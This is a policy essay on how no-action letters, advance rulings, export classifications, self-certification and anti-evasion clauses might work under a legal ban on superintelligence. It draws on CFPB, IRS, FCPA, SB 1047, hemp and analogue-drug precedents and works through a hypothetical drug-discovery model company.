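When the CFPB ended the letter, it said it had never done the analysis needed to decide whether the model broke the law, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022), a law-firm summary. The agency worried that the public might mistake its promise for an endorsement. An independent monitor, whom Upstart had appointed after complaints from nonprofit groups, later found significant disparities in approvals for Black applicants. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2019 results, which compared Upstart's model with a conventional one, since a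 model can be no worse than the usual method and still turn down a larger share of Black applicants than of white ones. The disparity also doesn't prove illegal discrimination, because a lender may be able to justify it. The monitor and Upstart could not agree on how to settle that question, and the monitor ended the relationship.

The CFPB let its policy on no-action letters expire in September 2022, concluding that the letters had not helped consumers as intended. The agency also found too little transparency and outside participation, according to *CFPB ending no-action letter, sandbox policies* (2022), an announcement by ICBA, a community bankers' association that had supported the policy. In January 2025 the CFPB issued a stricter version, its *Policy Statement on No-Action Letters* (2025). New leadership withdrew it in May 2025 along with dozens of other documents, according to Morgan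 Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* (2025) quotes the agency's acting head as saying that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final".

| Version | Promise | How a letter ends early | Action over past conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 letter | Staff have no present plan to recommend action | Staff may revoke it at any time for any reason | Possible if the facts were wrong or the firm broke a condition |
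| 2020 letter | The agency will not act | The agency may end it, for example if the firm breaks the terms | Only if the firm's failure to follow the terms caused substantial injury |
| 2025 policy | The agency will not act | Automatically, if the firm materially changes the product without approval | Only if such a failure harmed consumers, or the agency granted the letter unlawfully |

The 2025 policy would have left a firm open to punishment if the agency had made a legal mistake in granting its letter, and even a careful firm could not have guarded against that.

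### Models that change after the letter

Upstart has said that its model learns from daily repayment records. The imaginary drug company might likewise retrain its model whenever its laboratory finished a batch of experiments. If every retraining needed a new letter, the company would spend most of its time waiting. But a letter that covered all later versions would cover models that the staff had never examined.

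The staff could instead promise not to act as long as each version used no more than 3 × 10²⁴ operations in total, accepted only molecular structures as input, and passed a published test of whether it helps with chemical weapons. The company could then retrain without a new letter, but would need one before letting chemists type questions in English. Such limits would work less well for the software firm's coding assistant, because a general model can gain an unexpected ability without breaking any limit the staff set.

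### Who gets the letters

TurnKey's lawyer had to argue from Supreme Court cases and a line of earlier letters, and a university spin-off may not be able to pay for that. The CFPB also saw a problem with how a letter affects competition. Other lenders had similar models, but Banking Dive noted in 2019 that only Upstart had a letter. Upstart became a market leader after getting it and went public in December 2020, weeks after the letter was renewed. The letter may have helped Upstart grow, but a good model would also have attracted banks.

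The 2025 policy tried to remove the advantage. The agency would publish each application for 60 days of comment, invite competitors to apply, and refuse to approve a letter on any topic for only one firm. It would also forbid recipients to advertise their letters and generally refuse applications that its former lawyers submitted for companies.

Some of these rules would suit an AI ban poorly. An AI company would be reluctant to publish its training methods, and the regulator would not want them published either if they made dangerous models cheaper to build. A 60-day comment period would slow the replies further.

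Turning repeated answers into rules would do more for small firms. In 1970 the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, urged the SEC to put the positions behind its letters into rules as far as it could. Lockhart (1970), in *SEC No-Action Letters Under Section 4 of the Securities Act*, had studied letters to people who wanted to sell unregistered shares. In 1972 the SEC adopted Rule 144, a safe harbor for many of those sales. An AI regulator that had answered a dozen similar requests about drug-discovery models could likewise publish its conditions as a rule, and the next company could follow them without requesting a letter.

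### Prosecutors and later governments

The SEC can bring civil cases, but only the Justice Department can bring federal criminal ones. The AI department's staff could likewise promise not to recommend a prosecution, while another agency kept the power to bring one. A defendant might still argue that the staff had misled it. In United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp. (1973), the Supreme Court held that a company accused of polluting a river could try to show that the responsible agency had misled it into thinking its conduct was lawful. But staff who write no-action letters expressly decline to say that the conduct is lawful, which makes the argument much weaker.

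Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring a charge, and a presidential term lasts four, so a new administration can prosecute conduct that the previous one chose to tolerate. In 2013 the Justice Department told its prosecutors to give low priority to marijuana businesses that followed state law, although federal law still banned the drug. Attorney General Jeff Sessions withdrew that guidance in January 2018 and left the choice to local federal prosecutors. Few of them brought cases against such businesses, but the owners could not have counted on that.

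Suppose that half of the drug company's 2% risk of conviction came from prosecutors who would take office after the letter. Even if the letter removed the other half, the company's expected loss from conviction would still be $15 million. The project is worth $20 million, so the company would go ahead only if the letter cost less than $5 million in fees and delay.

Under a ban on possession, a new government could revoke a company's no-action letter and prosecute the company for keeping the model after that day, without punishing any past conduct. A hospital that used the model to choose treatments might have to stop overnight, so a fair statute would give it time to find a replacement.

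A government that opposed the ban could also use letters to stop enforcing it. A 2024 law barred app stores from carrying TikTok after 19 January 2025 unless its Chinese owner sold it, with penalties of up to $5,000 per user. President Trump ordered the Attorney General not to enforce the law, and Apple and Google restored the app in February after she wrote to reassure them. Trump has said that his government would encourage superintelligence. If officials could send letters to the frontier laboratories, a future president who shared that view could suspend the ban without Congress repealing it. Supporters of a ban would have good reason to forbid letters for any system trained with more than a set amount of compute.

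### A promise that officials can take back

An agency can reasonably issue no-action letters when it can correct its mistakes. If a speculative market had developed in TurnKey's tokens, the staff could have withdrawn their letter and buyers could have sued. If supporters of a ban are right about the danger, nobody could correct the mistake after a letter had let a company build a superintelligence.

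Such a mistake is more likely because the staff rely on the applicant's account. In the earlier calculation, an advance ruling cost $4 million and its examination caught nine dangerous projects in ten, so the drug model was worth allowing if a disaster would cost less than $16 trillion. Suppose a letter costs only $200,000, but the staff check little and catch three in ten. The chance that an approved project is dangerous then falls from 1 in 100,000 to 7 in a million, and the model is worth allowing only if a disaster would cost less than about $2.8 trillion. That is only a little higher than the $2 trillion limit with no check.

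A false statement makes a letter void, and lying to a federal agency is a crime. These rules protect the public from most applicants who might exaggerate, but not from those who misunderstand what their models can do.

No-action letters fit small projects better than large ones. If the staff give a letter to a researcher who trains a small model to lie and later change their minds, they can tell her to delete the model, and probably nothing terrible will have happened in the meantime. The staff would also learn what experiments researchers are doing, which would help them write rules. But the letter wouldn't protect her much unless the Justice Department agreed to it and there were some safeguard against the next government reversing it.

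Congress could provide both by forbidding prosecution for conduct covered by an unrevoked letter, as long as the applicant told the truth. But the staff would then be giving up the government's right to prosecute, so they would have to check an applicant's facts almost as carefully as for a binding decision, and the letters would take much longer to issue.

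## Advance rulings and pre-clearance

If Congress made no-action letters binding on prosecutors, and officials checked each applicant's facts before signing, the letters would in effect be advance rulings, which are best known from tax. According to the IMF's *Should Taxpayers Be Able to Obtain Binding Advance Rulings?*, taxpayers generally request them to be certain how the authorities will treat a planned transaction. A taxpayer can go ahead without a ruling if he accepts the risk.

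An American software company that sells abroad may come across three arrangements. It self-certifies most of its products, deciding for itself how the export rules classify them. If it is unsure, it can ask the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a voluntary ruling. Some products with strong encryption need pre-clearance, meaning the company must file a request before it can use the usual exception from licensing. Reviewers at Fort Meade, where the National Security Agency has its headquarters, also examine these requests. If BIS has not objected within 30 days, the company may ship the product.

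Press accounts of the Sanders–Casar bill, which would require pre-clearance for advanced AI, describe no procedure for a smaller developer to ask whether the permanent ban covers its model.

### Export classification

An exporter needs to know which entry on the Commerce Control List describes its product, because the entry determines which countries it can sell to without a licence. The exporter may also have to find out whether the product is a military item, which the State Department controls under separate rules.

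| Request | Question | Official deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Classification, to BIS | Which entry on the list, if any, describes this item? | 14 days |
| Advisory opinion, to BIS | Does this sale to this buyer need a licence, and is BIS likely to grant one? | 30 days |
| Commodity jurisdiction, to the State Department | Do the military export rules cover this item? | After 45 days, the applicant may ask for faster handling |

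A classification request can cover up to six items. According to BIS, the exporter must supply technical specifications and either recommend a classification and justify it or explain why the item is hard to classify. This saves officials work because they start from the exporter's analysis. An AI regulator could similarly require developers to state whether their system has each precursor trait and explain why.

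The protection has a large gap. BIS can tell an exporter that a product is not on its list, but the State Department may still regard the product as military, and selling it without that department's licence can be a crime. *The Jurisdictional Scope of Commodity Classification Determinations and Advisory Opinions* (2010) amended BIS's rules to make clear that its answers do not settle whether a product is military. BIS is also not obliged to grant a licence after issuing an advisory opinion that it probably will.

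Some export control entries cover any part that is "specially designed" for a controlled product, apart from certain excluded parts. An exporter whose part differs slightly in form or fit from an excluded one can ask BIS to confirm that the difference is too minor to matter. BIS can do so only if the Commerce, State and Defense departments all agree. Even then, the exporter can't cite the answer as evidence that the part falls under BIS's rules and not the State Department's.

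BIS can miss its deadlines. In August 2025 Reuters reported that turmoil at the bureau had stalled thousands of licence applications, and one American official called the backlog the longest in more than 30 years. The same bureau handles classification requests. An exporter that needs a licence has to wait for it, but one that has asked for a voluntary classification can give up and rely on its lawyers.

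In January 2025 BIS also created a classification request for AI models, as part of a rule controlling the weights, or parameters, of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer could ask BIS to confirm that its model was exempt because training it took fewer operations than would be needed to match the most capable published model, judged by an average of widely used benchmarks. This threshold would have risen as published models improved, and officials would have had to estimate how much compute a given level of ability requires. But in May 2025 the Commerce Department said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, so officials have had little practice making these estimates.

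### The Justice Department's opinions on bribery

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 makes it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials. Whether a payment is a bribe can be hard to judge, particularly when the recipient is a state-owned company. Since 1980 a company has been able to ask the Justice Department before it pays.

DOJ's *Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Opinion Procedure* requires the company to describe a real transaction, hand over all the documents and have a senior officer certify that the account is complete. The department has 30 days to answer. If it approves the plan, a court must presume that the company obeyed the law unless the government shows that it more likely than not broke it. This protects the company much more than a staff letter does. Other agencies are not bound by the department's opinions, but the Securities and Exchange Commission follows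 them anyway, according to *Worth the Wait* (2020), a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray.

Companies rarely use DOJ's opinion procedure. DOJ's *Summaries for Opinion and Review Procedure Releases* lists 22 releases between 1980 and 1992, and its *Opinion Procedure Releases* lists 43 between 1993 and 2023. Of these 65 releases in 44 years, only four came after 2014. A department official complained in 2018 that companies were not asking for opinions often enough.

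The 2020 opinion helps explain why. An American investment firm had bought assets from a subsidiary of a foreign bank and wanted to pay another of the bank's affiliates for its help. A foreign government indirectly owned most of the bank. According to Orrick's *DOJ Issues First FCPA Opinion in Six Years* (2020), DOJ approved the payment because it was going to a company, not an individual, for specific and legitimate services, and because the affiliate's chief compliance officer had certified the facts. But the answer took about nine months and several rounds of questions, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *US DOJ breaks six year hiatus with FCPA advisory opinion*. DOJ still met its 30-day deadline, because the clock restarts whenever it asks for more information.

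The law firm Paul Hastings adds that a company takes a risk by drawing the Department of Justice's attention to a doubtful deal. If the company withdraws its request, the department can keep the documents and use them for any governmental purpose.

Demand for advance rulings also depends on how much companies fear enforcement. President Trump ordered a pause in new bribery investigations in February 2025, and McBride, in *The State Of FCPA Enforcement*, describes the record since then as thin. But fear can't be the whole explanation, because DOJ issued only 16 opinions from 2007 to 2014, even though Siemens agreed to pay American authorities $800 million over bribery during that period.

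### Why taxpayers avoid rulings

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) issues advance rulings in private letters. A taxpayer can rely on the letter if they carry out the transaction substantially as described. Scholars call such rulings indispensable, but Givati (2009), in *Resolving Legal Uncertainty*, found that taxpayers seldom ask for them. The IRS issued 5,782 letters in 1981 and only 1,436 in 2007. Disputes with the IRS were nonetheless common in 2007, when taxpayers filed 30,869 tax cases in court and 79,479 appeals within the agency.

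Neither the fee nor the wait explains this well. The fee rose to $10,000 by 2007, but letters were already scarce when they were free or nearly free. A letter usually took three to six months and could take a year, but an IRS official generally met the taxpayer within 21 days and, where possible, told him how the IRS would rule.

Givati thinks the main reasons are strategic:

- The IRS audited about 1% of individual and corporate returns in 2007, but it reads every request for a ruling.
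- Auditors examined nearly every large company in some industries, but they could still miss a doubtful item. A request points straight to it.
- The specialists who write rulings make fewer mistakes than local auditors. Taxpayers prefer the auditors, because they can appeal a mistake that costs them money and keep quiet about one that saves them money.
- The IRS publishes its rulings with the names removed, and other taxpayers cite them. Officials may therefore refuse in a ruling what they would let pass in an audit.
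- A taxpayer who has already done the deal can't abandon it. If the IRS is afraid of losing in court, it may have to accept his reading of the law.

He finds two reasons to ask for a ruling, and thinks both are usually weaker than the reasons not to. A ruling protects the taxpayer from penalties, but taxpayers who follow a defensible reading of an unclear law rarely pay penalties anyway. A taxpayer can also threaten to drop the deal if the IRS refuses, but this works only when dropping the deal would reduce the tax the IRS collects.

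His numbers measure unmet demand only roughly, because many tax disputes are about facts that an advance ruling can't settle, such as whether a man used his car for work, and because one published letter may answer the same question for hundreds of taxpayers. Still, his account of withdrawn requests supports him. From 2002 to 2006 taxpayers made about 1,652 requests a year and withdrew about 320 of them, commonly after learning that the answer would be no. The IRS then notified the office that examined the taxpayer's returns.

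### Would an AI laboratory ask?

A laboratory might find a way to train models with a third of the usual computation, keep the method secret, and want to know whether its next model would break the ban.

In some respects Givati's argument applies more strongly to the laboratory than to a taxpayer. Removing the name protects a taxpayer reasonably well, but the laboratory's secret is its method, and a published ruling that described it would help competitors even if they didn't know whose it was. The regulator's officials would also know the method. Federal employees commit a crime if they leak trade secrets, but they could take a job at a rival and bring what they know, and outsiders could steal files. In 2015 the government disclosed that hackers had taken records on more than 21 million people from its personnel office. A regulator that held training plans from every laboratory would attract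 hackers too.

A ban on possession creates a problem for advance rulings that tax law doesn't have. A laboratory that asks about its next model has to describe the one it already owns, and officials might conclude that the existing model is illegal. A developer who has trained nothing yet takes much less risk by asking.

Two of Givati's other points about tax rulings would be reversed under a ban on superintelligence, because the penalties would be much harsher. A taxpayer can tolerate an auditor's mistake because he can appeal it and get his money back. A developer facing prison and the end of his company would much rather have an expert decide early than a jury decide late. Protection from penalties, which Givati thinks matters little in tax, would be the developer's main reason to ask for a ruling.

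Managers can go to prison for bribery, yet they almost never ask for an advance ruling, which is a reason not to expect too much from such rulings. But a company with doubts about a payment can usually cancel it and do business another way, while a drug company can't easily make a useful model that contains no information about poisons. Demand for rulings would therefore probably be higher under a superintelligence ban, especially among small firms. A frontier laboratory with millions of people depending on its products might instead expect that no government would dare to dissolve it, and it may get a more favorable ruling if it builds first.

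### Self-certification in SB 1047

A legislature can spare developers from giving secrets to officials by letting developers decide for themselves whether they qualify for an exemption. California considered this in Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The bill would have imposed safety duties on developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train. Early drafts let a developer claim a "limited duty exemption" from most of those duties.

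The 5 June version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) would have exempted some models from its ordinary duties. Before training began, the developer had to be able to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would neither have nor come close to having a hazardous capability, even after later modifications. It could claim the exemption if the model would be no more capable in general than a smaller model that plainly lacked such capabilities, or than another exempt model. It then had to certify its reasons to the state under penalty of perjury. A developer that made an honest mistake would have been protected if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it had met the ordinary duties.

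An Assembly committee removed the exemption that June. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) gives two reasons. The first came from the California Chamber of Commerce, which complained that a developer could not know whether a model qualified without training it, and could not train it without knowing. The Chamber overstated the problem, because under the June text an unsure developer could still train the model after adopting the bill's precautions, such as a shutdown capability and a written safety protocol. But the Chamber was right that developers seeking the exemption had to swear to the properties of a model that did not yet exist.

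The committee's other reason, which is harder to answer, was that the bill assumed models above the threshold were inherently risky, so exempting some of them on their makers' word made little sense. The bill no longer contained the exemption when Governor Newsom vetoed it that September.

Perjury is a weak safeguard here as well, because it punishes only people who swear to something they don't believe. A developer who sincerely expects his model to be harmless does not commit perjury by swearing that it is, and supporters of a superintelligence ban worry most about such optimistic developers. The 30-day correction period would also be too long, since a model could cause harm before anyone reported the mistake.

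### Judging a model before it exists

An official who rules before training must, like the developer, predict what the model will be able to do. Both know how much computation and what data the run will use, and what inputs the model will accept. They can also train small versions and extrapolate. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 describes predicting the model's score on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. But on another test, where earlier models had done worse as they grew, GPT-4 reversed the trend. A regulator who relied on extrapolation would predict many abilities roughly right and occasionally get one wrong.

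Extrapolation should work better for the drug company's model than for a general chatbot, because a model that accepts only molecules and returns a ranking has few ways to behave unexpectedly.

Officials can address the remaining uncertainty by ruling on the plan before training and again on the finished model before anyone uses it. The law must then protect the developer between the two rulings, because otherwise she could commit a crime by possessing the model that officials had told her to train and bring to them for testing.

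### A sample ruling process

A ban could include a procedure along these lines:

- Any developer may apply before training a model. The application gives the planned operations, data, inputs, outputs and users, and the results of a pilot model trained with about 1% of the computation. The developer also gives her own answer for each precursor trait, and a senior officer certifies the facts.
- The AI department and the Justice Department decide together, first on the plan and again after testing the finished model, which stays offline until then.
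- They have 60 days for the plan and 30 for the finished model, and may stop the clock once to ask for missing information.
- If they don't answer in time, a project of less than 10²³ operations in total has approval. A larger one does not, but a court can order them to decide within 14 days.
- After six months the department publishes the question, the answer and the conditions, but no names or training methods.
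- A ruling lasts two years, and lapses if training has not begun within six months. If the developer applies in time to renew it, it stays in force until the department decides.
- The department may revoke a ruling if it learns that the model can do more than the ruling assumed. Revocation applies only to later conduct.
- Nobody commits a crime under the ban by relying in good faith on a ruling that is in force, provided that the applicant told the truth and followed the conditions.

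The statute would also have to protect the pilot run, for example by allowing any offline pilot that uses fewer than 10²³ operations and that the developer reports in advance.

The hardest choice is what happens when the office doesn't answer by the deadline. If silence means approval, an overworked office lets through applications that nobody has read, but if it means refusal, the office loses nothing by ignoring applications, and lawful work stops. Export officials and drug regulators both accept silent approval in some cases, but wrongly approving a shipment of encryption software can't cause human extinction. Allowing silent approval only below a size limit is a compromise, and people who expect extinction would set the limit lower or have no silent approval at all. Letting officials pause the clock only once to ask questions prevents them from stretching a 60-day review to nine months.

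Limited publication would help developers who can't afford to apply, but it would still deter some applicants. International Tax Review's *Authorities and taxpayers say ‘rulings have got a bad rep’* reports that tax directors are shying away from rulings as disclosure rules expand. But secrecy has worse effects. In 2014 journalists published hundreds of leaked rulings in which Luxembourg had approved arrangements that sharply cut multinational companies' taxes. Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, asks whether publication would be enough to prevent such abuse or whether governments should abolish advance rulings. For a superintelligence ban, independent auditors with security clearances could read the full files and report to Congress on whether the department treats similar laboratories alike.

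The good-faith defence is stronger than the presumption in bribery law, which prosecutors can rebut and which covers only the parties that joined the request. The defence would also cover a hospital that buys the drug company's model, or the bank that lends the company money. Under *Article II* of MIRI's draft treaty, by contrast, a developer above the limits is presumed to be aiming at superintelligence unless it gets approval.

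Even a binding ruling doesn't bind a higher authority. Ireland's tax office approved Apple's tax arrangements in 1991 and 2007. In 2016 the European Commission decided that the rulings had given Apple illegal state aid and ordered Ireland to recover up to €13 billion, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. If an international agency enforced a ban on superintelligence, a developer would want that agency's approval as well as its own government's.

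### The drug-discovery model in the process

The company trains a pilot with 3 × 10²² operations, which takes about 17 hours on its thousand H100s. It includes the results in its application and proposes that its model has none of the precursor traits. The examiners agree about hacking, deception and AI research. They are less sure about chemical weapons, because the pilot already ranks some nerve agents as highly toxic.

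The company could remove the toxicity data, but then the model would recommend poisonous drugs. The examiners approve the plan on four conditions. The model must accept only molecular structures and stay on the company's own servers. The company must log every query, and its software must withhold any molecule above a set toxicity. The company gets its answer on day 60 and then trains the model for 70 days. The examiners test the finished model for 30 days and try to get nerve agents past the filter. The company can use the model 160 days after it applied, 90 days later than it could have without a ruling.

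It can still lose money. Suppose the plan has an 80% chance of approval and the finished model has a 90% chance. Suppose also that the ruling costs $4 million in fees and delay whether or not the plan is approved, and that the company rents its chips for $2.50 an hour each, or $4.2 million for the run.

| Outcome | Chance | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both approvals | 72% | +$14.5 million |
| Finished model refused | 8% | −$8.2 million |
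| Plan refused | 20% | −$4 million |

The gain is the project's $20 million after training costs, minus the cost of the ruling and the remaining $1.5 million of expected legal loss. On average the company comes out about $9 million ahead, so it applies. It would not apply if it thought the finished model's chance of approval was below about 41%, even if its plan still had an 80% chance. Officials who readily approve plans but then refuse finished models would therefore deter applicants almost as much as a vague law would.

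Suppose that a year later the company's chemists want to connect the model to a language model that plans how to make each molecule. The ruling does not cover the combined system, because it takes instructions in English and would give a poisoner much more help, so the company has to apply again before it connects the two. If outside researchers instead show that the original model's filter is easy to defeat, the department can revoke the ruling. The company then has to stop using the model, but it and its customers are not liable for what they did before.

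### Who would do the examining

If the department receives 2,000 applications a year and each takes an examiner three weeks, it needs about 130 examiners working 46 weeks a year. If each examiner costs $400,000 a year with equipment and support, the total is $52 million, or $26,000 per application. That is far less than the $4 million the drug company is prepared to pay, so the department could cover its costs from fees, though it would have to waive them for universities and small firms.

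Hiring the examiners would be harder than funding their positions, because most federal salaries are capped at around $200,000 and the leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times that. Congress could allow higher pay, as it does for some financial regulators. It could also bar examiners from working for an applicant for a year or two after they leave, which would protect secrets but deter some of the people the department most needs.

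The Food and Drug Administration has charged drug companies for reviews since 1992, and in return has promised to meet deadlines. It hired more reviewers, and approval times fell. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The agency disputed this. An examiner with a difficult AI application would feel the same pressure near the deadline. If a dangerous model escapes, there may be no chance to recall it, so the examiner should probably refuse the application and let the developer apply again without paying a second fee.

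## Clauses that stop exemptions from being exploited

An examiner can refuse a suspicious application for a ruling, but nobody examines a company that simply meets the wording of an exemption. Nvidia redesigned its chips to fall just inside the export limits, and executives cancelled trading plans when good news was coming. Neither broke the rules they were using. Legislators often respond with an anti-evasion clause, which denies an exemption to conduct that meets its wording but defeats its purpose. The clause also burdens honest users, who relied on the exemption because they could check its wording and now have to guess how a court will interpret its purpose. The American exemption for hemp shows why legislators take that risk.

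### How the hemp exemption became a loophole

Hemp and marijuana are the same species. Farmers wanted to grow hemp, which does not make people high, for rope, cloth and seed, and Congress let them in the 2018 Farm Bill. The bill removed hemp from the federal definition of marijuana and defined it as cannabis, including every extract and derivative, with no more than 0.3% delta-9 THC by dry weight. Delta-9 THC is the plant's main intoxicating compound, and a laboratory can measure it, so farmers could find out whether their crops were legal.

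Manufacturers noticed that a THC limit set as a share of weight allows a lot of THC in a heavy product. *Intoxicating Hemp Products* (Watson, Okey and Glodosky, 2025), a research brief from Washington State's cannabis regulator, calculates that a 50-gram candy bar could contain 150 milligrams of THC and still count as hemp. A typical gummy has 2.5 to 10 milligrams.

The definition also counted only delta-9 THC. The plant contains traces of delta-8 THC, a milder intoxicant, but manufacturers can make it in large amounts from CBD, a hemp compound that doesn't make people high. Watson and colleagues cite a study that found more than 25 intoxicating hemp compounds for sale online.

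Estimates of the market differ widely. Cannabis Business Times' *How Big Is the U.S. Market for Delta-8 THC* (2024) cites estimates from the analytics firm Brightfield Group that sales of hemp-derived cannabinoids such as delta-8 THC, excluding CBD, grew from $200.5 million in 2020 to almost $2.8 billion in 2023. Whitney Economics (2026), a consultancy that serves the industry, puts the "total addressable market" at $38.7 billion. That figure relies on self-reported data from hemp businesses and seems to include CBD, so Brightfield's is the safer guide to spending on intoxicating products.

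The courts did not close the gap. AK Futures sold delta-8 vaping liquid under the brand name Cake and sued a distributor, Boyd Street Distro, for selling counterfeits. Boyd replied that nobody can own a trademark for an illegal product. In *AK Futures LLC v. Boyd Street Distro, LLC* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that the text plainly covered the liquid, because it came from cannabis and had no more than 0.3% delta-9 THC. The court found nothing in the definition or the exemption that limited it to industrial hemp. Miller Nash's *The Ninth Circuit Leaves Open the Delta-8 THC Legal Loophole*, a law-firm article, quotes the court's remark that if Congress had created a loophole by accident, "then it is for Congress to fix its mistake". The ruling came at an early stage of a dispute between two companies, so it did not settle what would happen in a prosecution. But another appeals court later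 read the exemption to cover THC-O, a compound that does not occur in the plant, though the DEA disagreed.

### The 2025 fix

Congress took almost seven years to act. In November 2025 it changed the definition in a spending law, with effect from 12 November 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to the Federal Definition of Hemp* (2025), the new definition differs from the old in four main ways:

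- The 0.3% limit applies to all forms of THC together.
- Hemp products may not contain cannabinoids that the plant cannot produce.
- Nor may they contain cannabinoids that the plant can produce but that someone made outside it.
- A finished product may have no more than 0.4 milligrams per container of THC and any other cannabinoid that has similar effects, or that its seller markets as having them.

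In September 2026 Congress postponed most of this until 11 December. Only the exclusion of compounds the plant cannot produce took effect on 12 November, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to the Statutory Definition of Hemp and Implications for Agricultural Policy* (2026).

By February 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was supposed to publish lists of the cannabinoids that the cannabis plant produces and those with effects like THC's. Angell (2026), in *FDA Is 9 Months Late In Publishing Legally Mandated Hemp Guidance*, reported on 9 November that it still had not done so. Sellers therefore had to guess whether the exclusion covered HHC, which may occur in the plant in trace amounts. PerezUribe Guinassi, in *Part of a federal ban on hemp products has now begun*, reported that many took it off their shelves to be safe, along with THC-O.

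Businesses had begun shrinking before the main limits applied. Texas Public Radio's *Texas hemp businesses hunker down ahead of federal THC ban* (2026) describes Tejas Tonic, a maker of hemp drinks that once sold in about 1,000 stores. Its revenue has fallen 80% from its peak and its workforce from 17 to three. Congress presumably intended some of that, but it is less clear that it intended to restrict non-intoxicating CBD oils that contain traces of THC. Reed (2026), in *THC ban takes effect in days*, reports that some of these oils exceed the limit per container. In December 2025, a month after signing the law, President Trump asked for a change to protect such products. The U.S. Hemp Roundtable, an industry group, says the limits would eliminate 95% of hemp cannabinoid products, though it has an incentive to choose a high figure.

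In early December Congress was still debating how to regulate hemp. The Hemp Guardrails Act, a bipartisan bill, would replace the 2025 approach with a higher THC limit, a minimum age of 21 and mandatory testing. Fourteen Republican senators had urged Trump to oppose any further delay. Enforcement may be weak in any case. Austin's police said in December that they would keep applying the state's 0.3% rule, and Watson and colleagues report that 43% of vape shops in states that had banned intoxicating hemp products still sold them.

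A seller can be fairly sure whether his product meets the 0.4-milligram limit, since he can have a bottle tested. But the limit also removes harmless products from sale. Congress could have avoided that by targeting only products that people use like marijuana, but then every seller would have had to guess what a jury would think of his product.

### Substantially similar drugs

Congress had taken that approach to other drugs in 1986. The Federal Analogue Act lets prosecutors treat an unlisted substance as a Schedule I drug if it is "substantially similar" to a drug in Schedule I or II and the seller meant people to consume it. The Second Circuit explained in a case about two synthetic stimulants that the substance must be similar in both chemical structure and effect. The effect requirement is also met if the seller intended or claimed a similar effect.

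Such a rule would probably have caught delta-8 at once, because its molecule differs from delta-9 only in the position of one double bond.

The Act protects defendants mainly by requiring prosecutors to prove knowledge. Stephen McFadden supplied a Virginia video shop with "bath salts", synthetic stimulants in packets labelled as not for human consumption. In *McFadden v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2015) held that a defendant must have known he was dealing with a controlled substance. Prosecutors can prove this by showing either that he knew the law controlled the substance, even if he could not name it, or that he knew the features that make it an analogue, even if he did not know the law covered it.

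This protects a shopkeeper who doesn't know what is in the packet much better than it protects a chemist. The chemist knows the structure and effects, so if a jury decides they are similar enough, his honest belief that they were not is no defence.

Chemists and courts have disagreed about how similar a substance must be to a banned drug for the ban to cover it. In 1992 a federal judge in Colorado dismissed charges over a drug called AET, partly because the government's chemists could not agree on whether its structure was substantially similar to that of two banned hallucinogens. A New York judge dismissed charges over 1,4-butanediol, an industrial solvent that the body turns into the sedative GHB, but an appeals court revived them in 2004. Each jury decides the question separately, so a seller cannot rely on someone else's acquittal as proof that the substance is legal.

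The uncertainty hasn't made the Act popular with law enforcement either. RAPS (2019), an association of drug regulation professionals, quotes an FDA study that called the definition ambiguous and criticized the need for prosecutors to prove similarity and intent each time a drug turns up. Brisson (2020), in the Syracuse Law Review, calls the federal legislation reactionary and inadequate against new synthetic drugs. The government often ends up listing the drug anyway, as it did with both stimulants in the Second Circuit's case.

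There is much less evidence that the Act deters research. It does not cover substances not intended for human consumption, or drugs that the FDA has cleared for human trials, so most laboratory work is outside it. Certara argues that no single expert can track by hand which compounds in a drug company's library might count as analogues in different countries, but it sells software that does this. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, warns that controlling whole classes of compounds may stifle innovation. Its warning applies better to the class-wide fentanyl ban than to the Analogue Act, and neither source counts abandoned projects.

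Florida tried to remove the guesswork by defining "substantially similar". In the 2017 text published by the Florida Senate, it means that the molecule differs from a controlled one by a single replacement of one atom or group of atoms with another. A chemist can check that in minutes, but a trafficker can avoid the definition by making two changes.

### How much doubt a clause brings back

An analogue rule would be worse for AI than for drugs. The requirement of a similar structure excludes most chemicals, but it would exclude few modern AI systems, because most of them, including many harmless ones, share the transformer design. Whether a developer was convicted would then depend on how a jury interpreted "similar effects".

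The imaginary drug company gives up its project if the risk of conviction is above about 1 in 75, or 1.3%. If an exemption leaves it with a 0.1% risk, it can accept at most another 1.2 percentage points from an anti-evasion clause. The company would therefore give up even if its lawyer were 98% sure that the clause did not apply, because that leaves a 2% chance that it does.

But some clauses of this kind do little harm. Rule 506, the safe harbor for private share sales, does not cover a transaction that is part of "a plan or scheme to evade" the duty to register, even if the transaction meets every condition. Companies use the rule anyway. An honest company rarely has a plan that a court could mistake for a scheme, and if it loses the exemption it usually has to refund its investors, which is costly but seldom puts it out of business.

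An anti-abuse clause brings back some of the legal uncertainty that an exemption removes, and how much depends on the clause's wording and penalty. A vague clause with a mild penalty may be tolerable, and so may a narrow clause with a severe one. But a vague clause enforced with prison and dissolution of the company would undo most of the certainty the exemption provided.

### What six tools cost honest users

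Legislators can choose from several ways to stop evasion, and often combine them. The table shows what each would mean for the drug company.

| Tool | What the company has to do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose test | Record why it designed the project as it did | A jury disbelieves its reasons |
| Adding related projects together | Count the operations in its other runs | Ordinary retraining takes the total over the limit |
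| Notice before relying on the exemption | Describe the project to the regulator in advance | It misses a form, or a rival learns its plans |
| Expiry date | Ask for renewal | The exemption lapses while the model is in use |
| Quick amendment by an agency | Follow changes to the rules | The limit falls after it has booked its chips |
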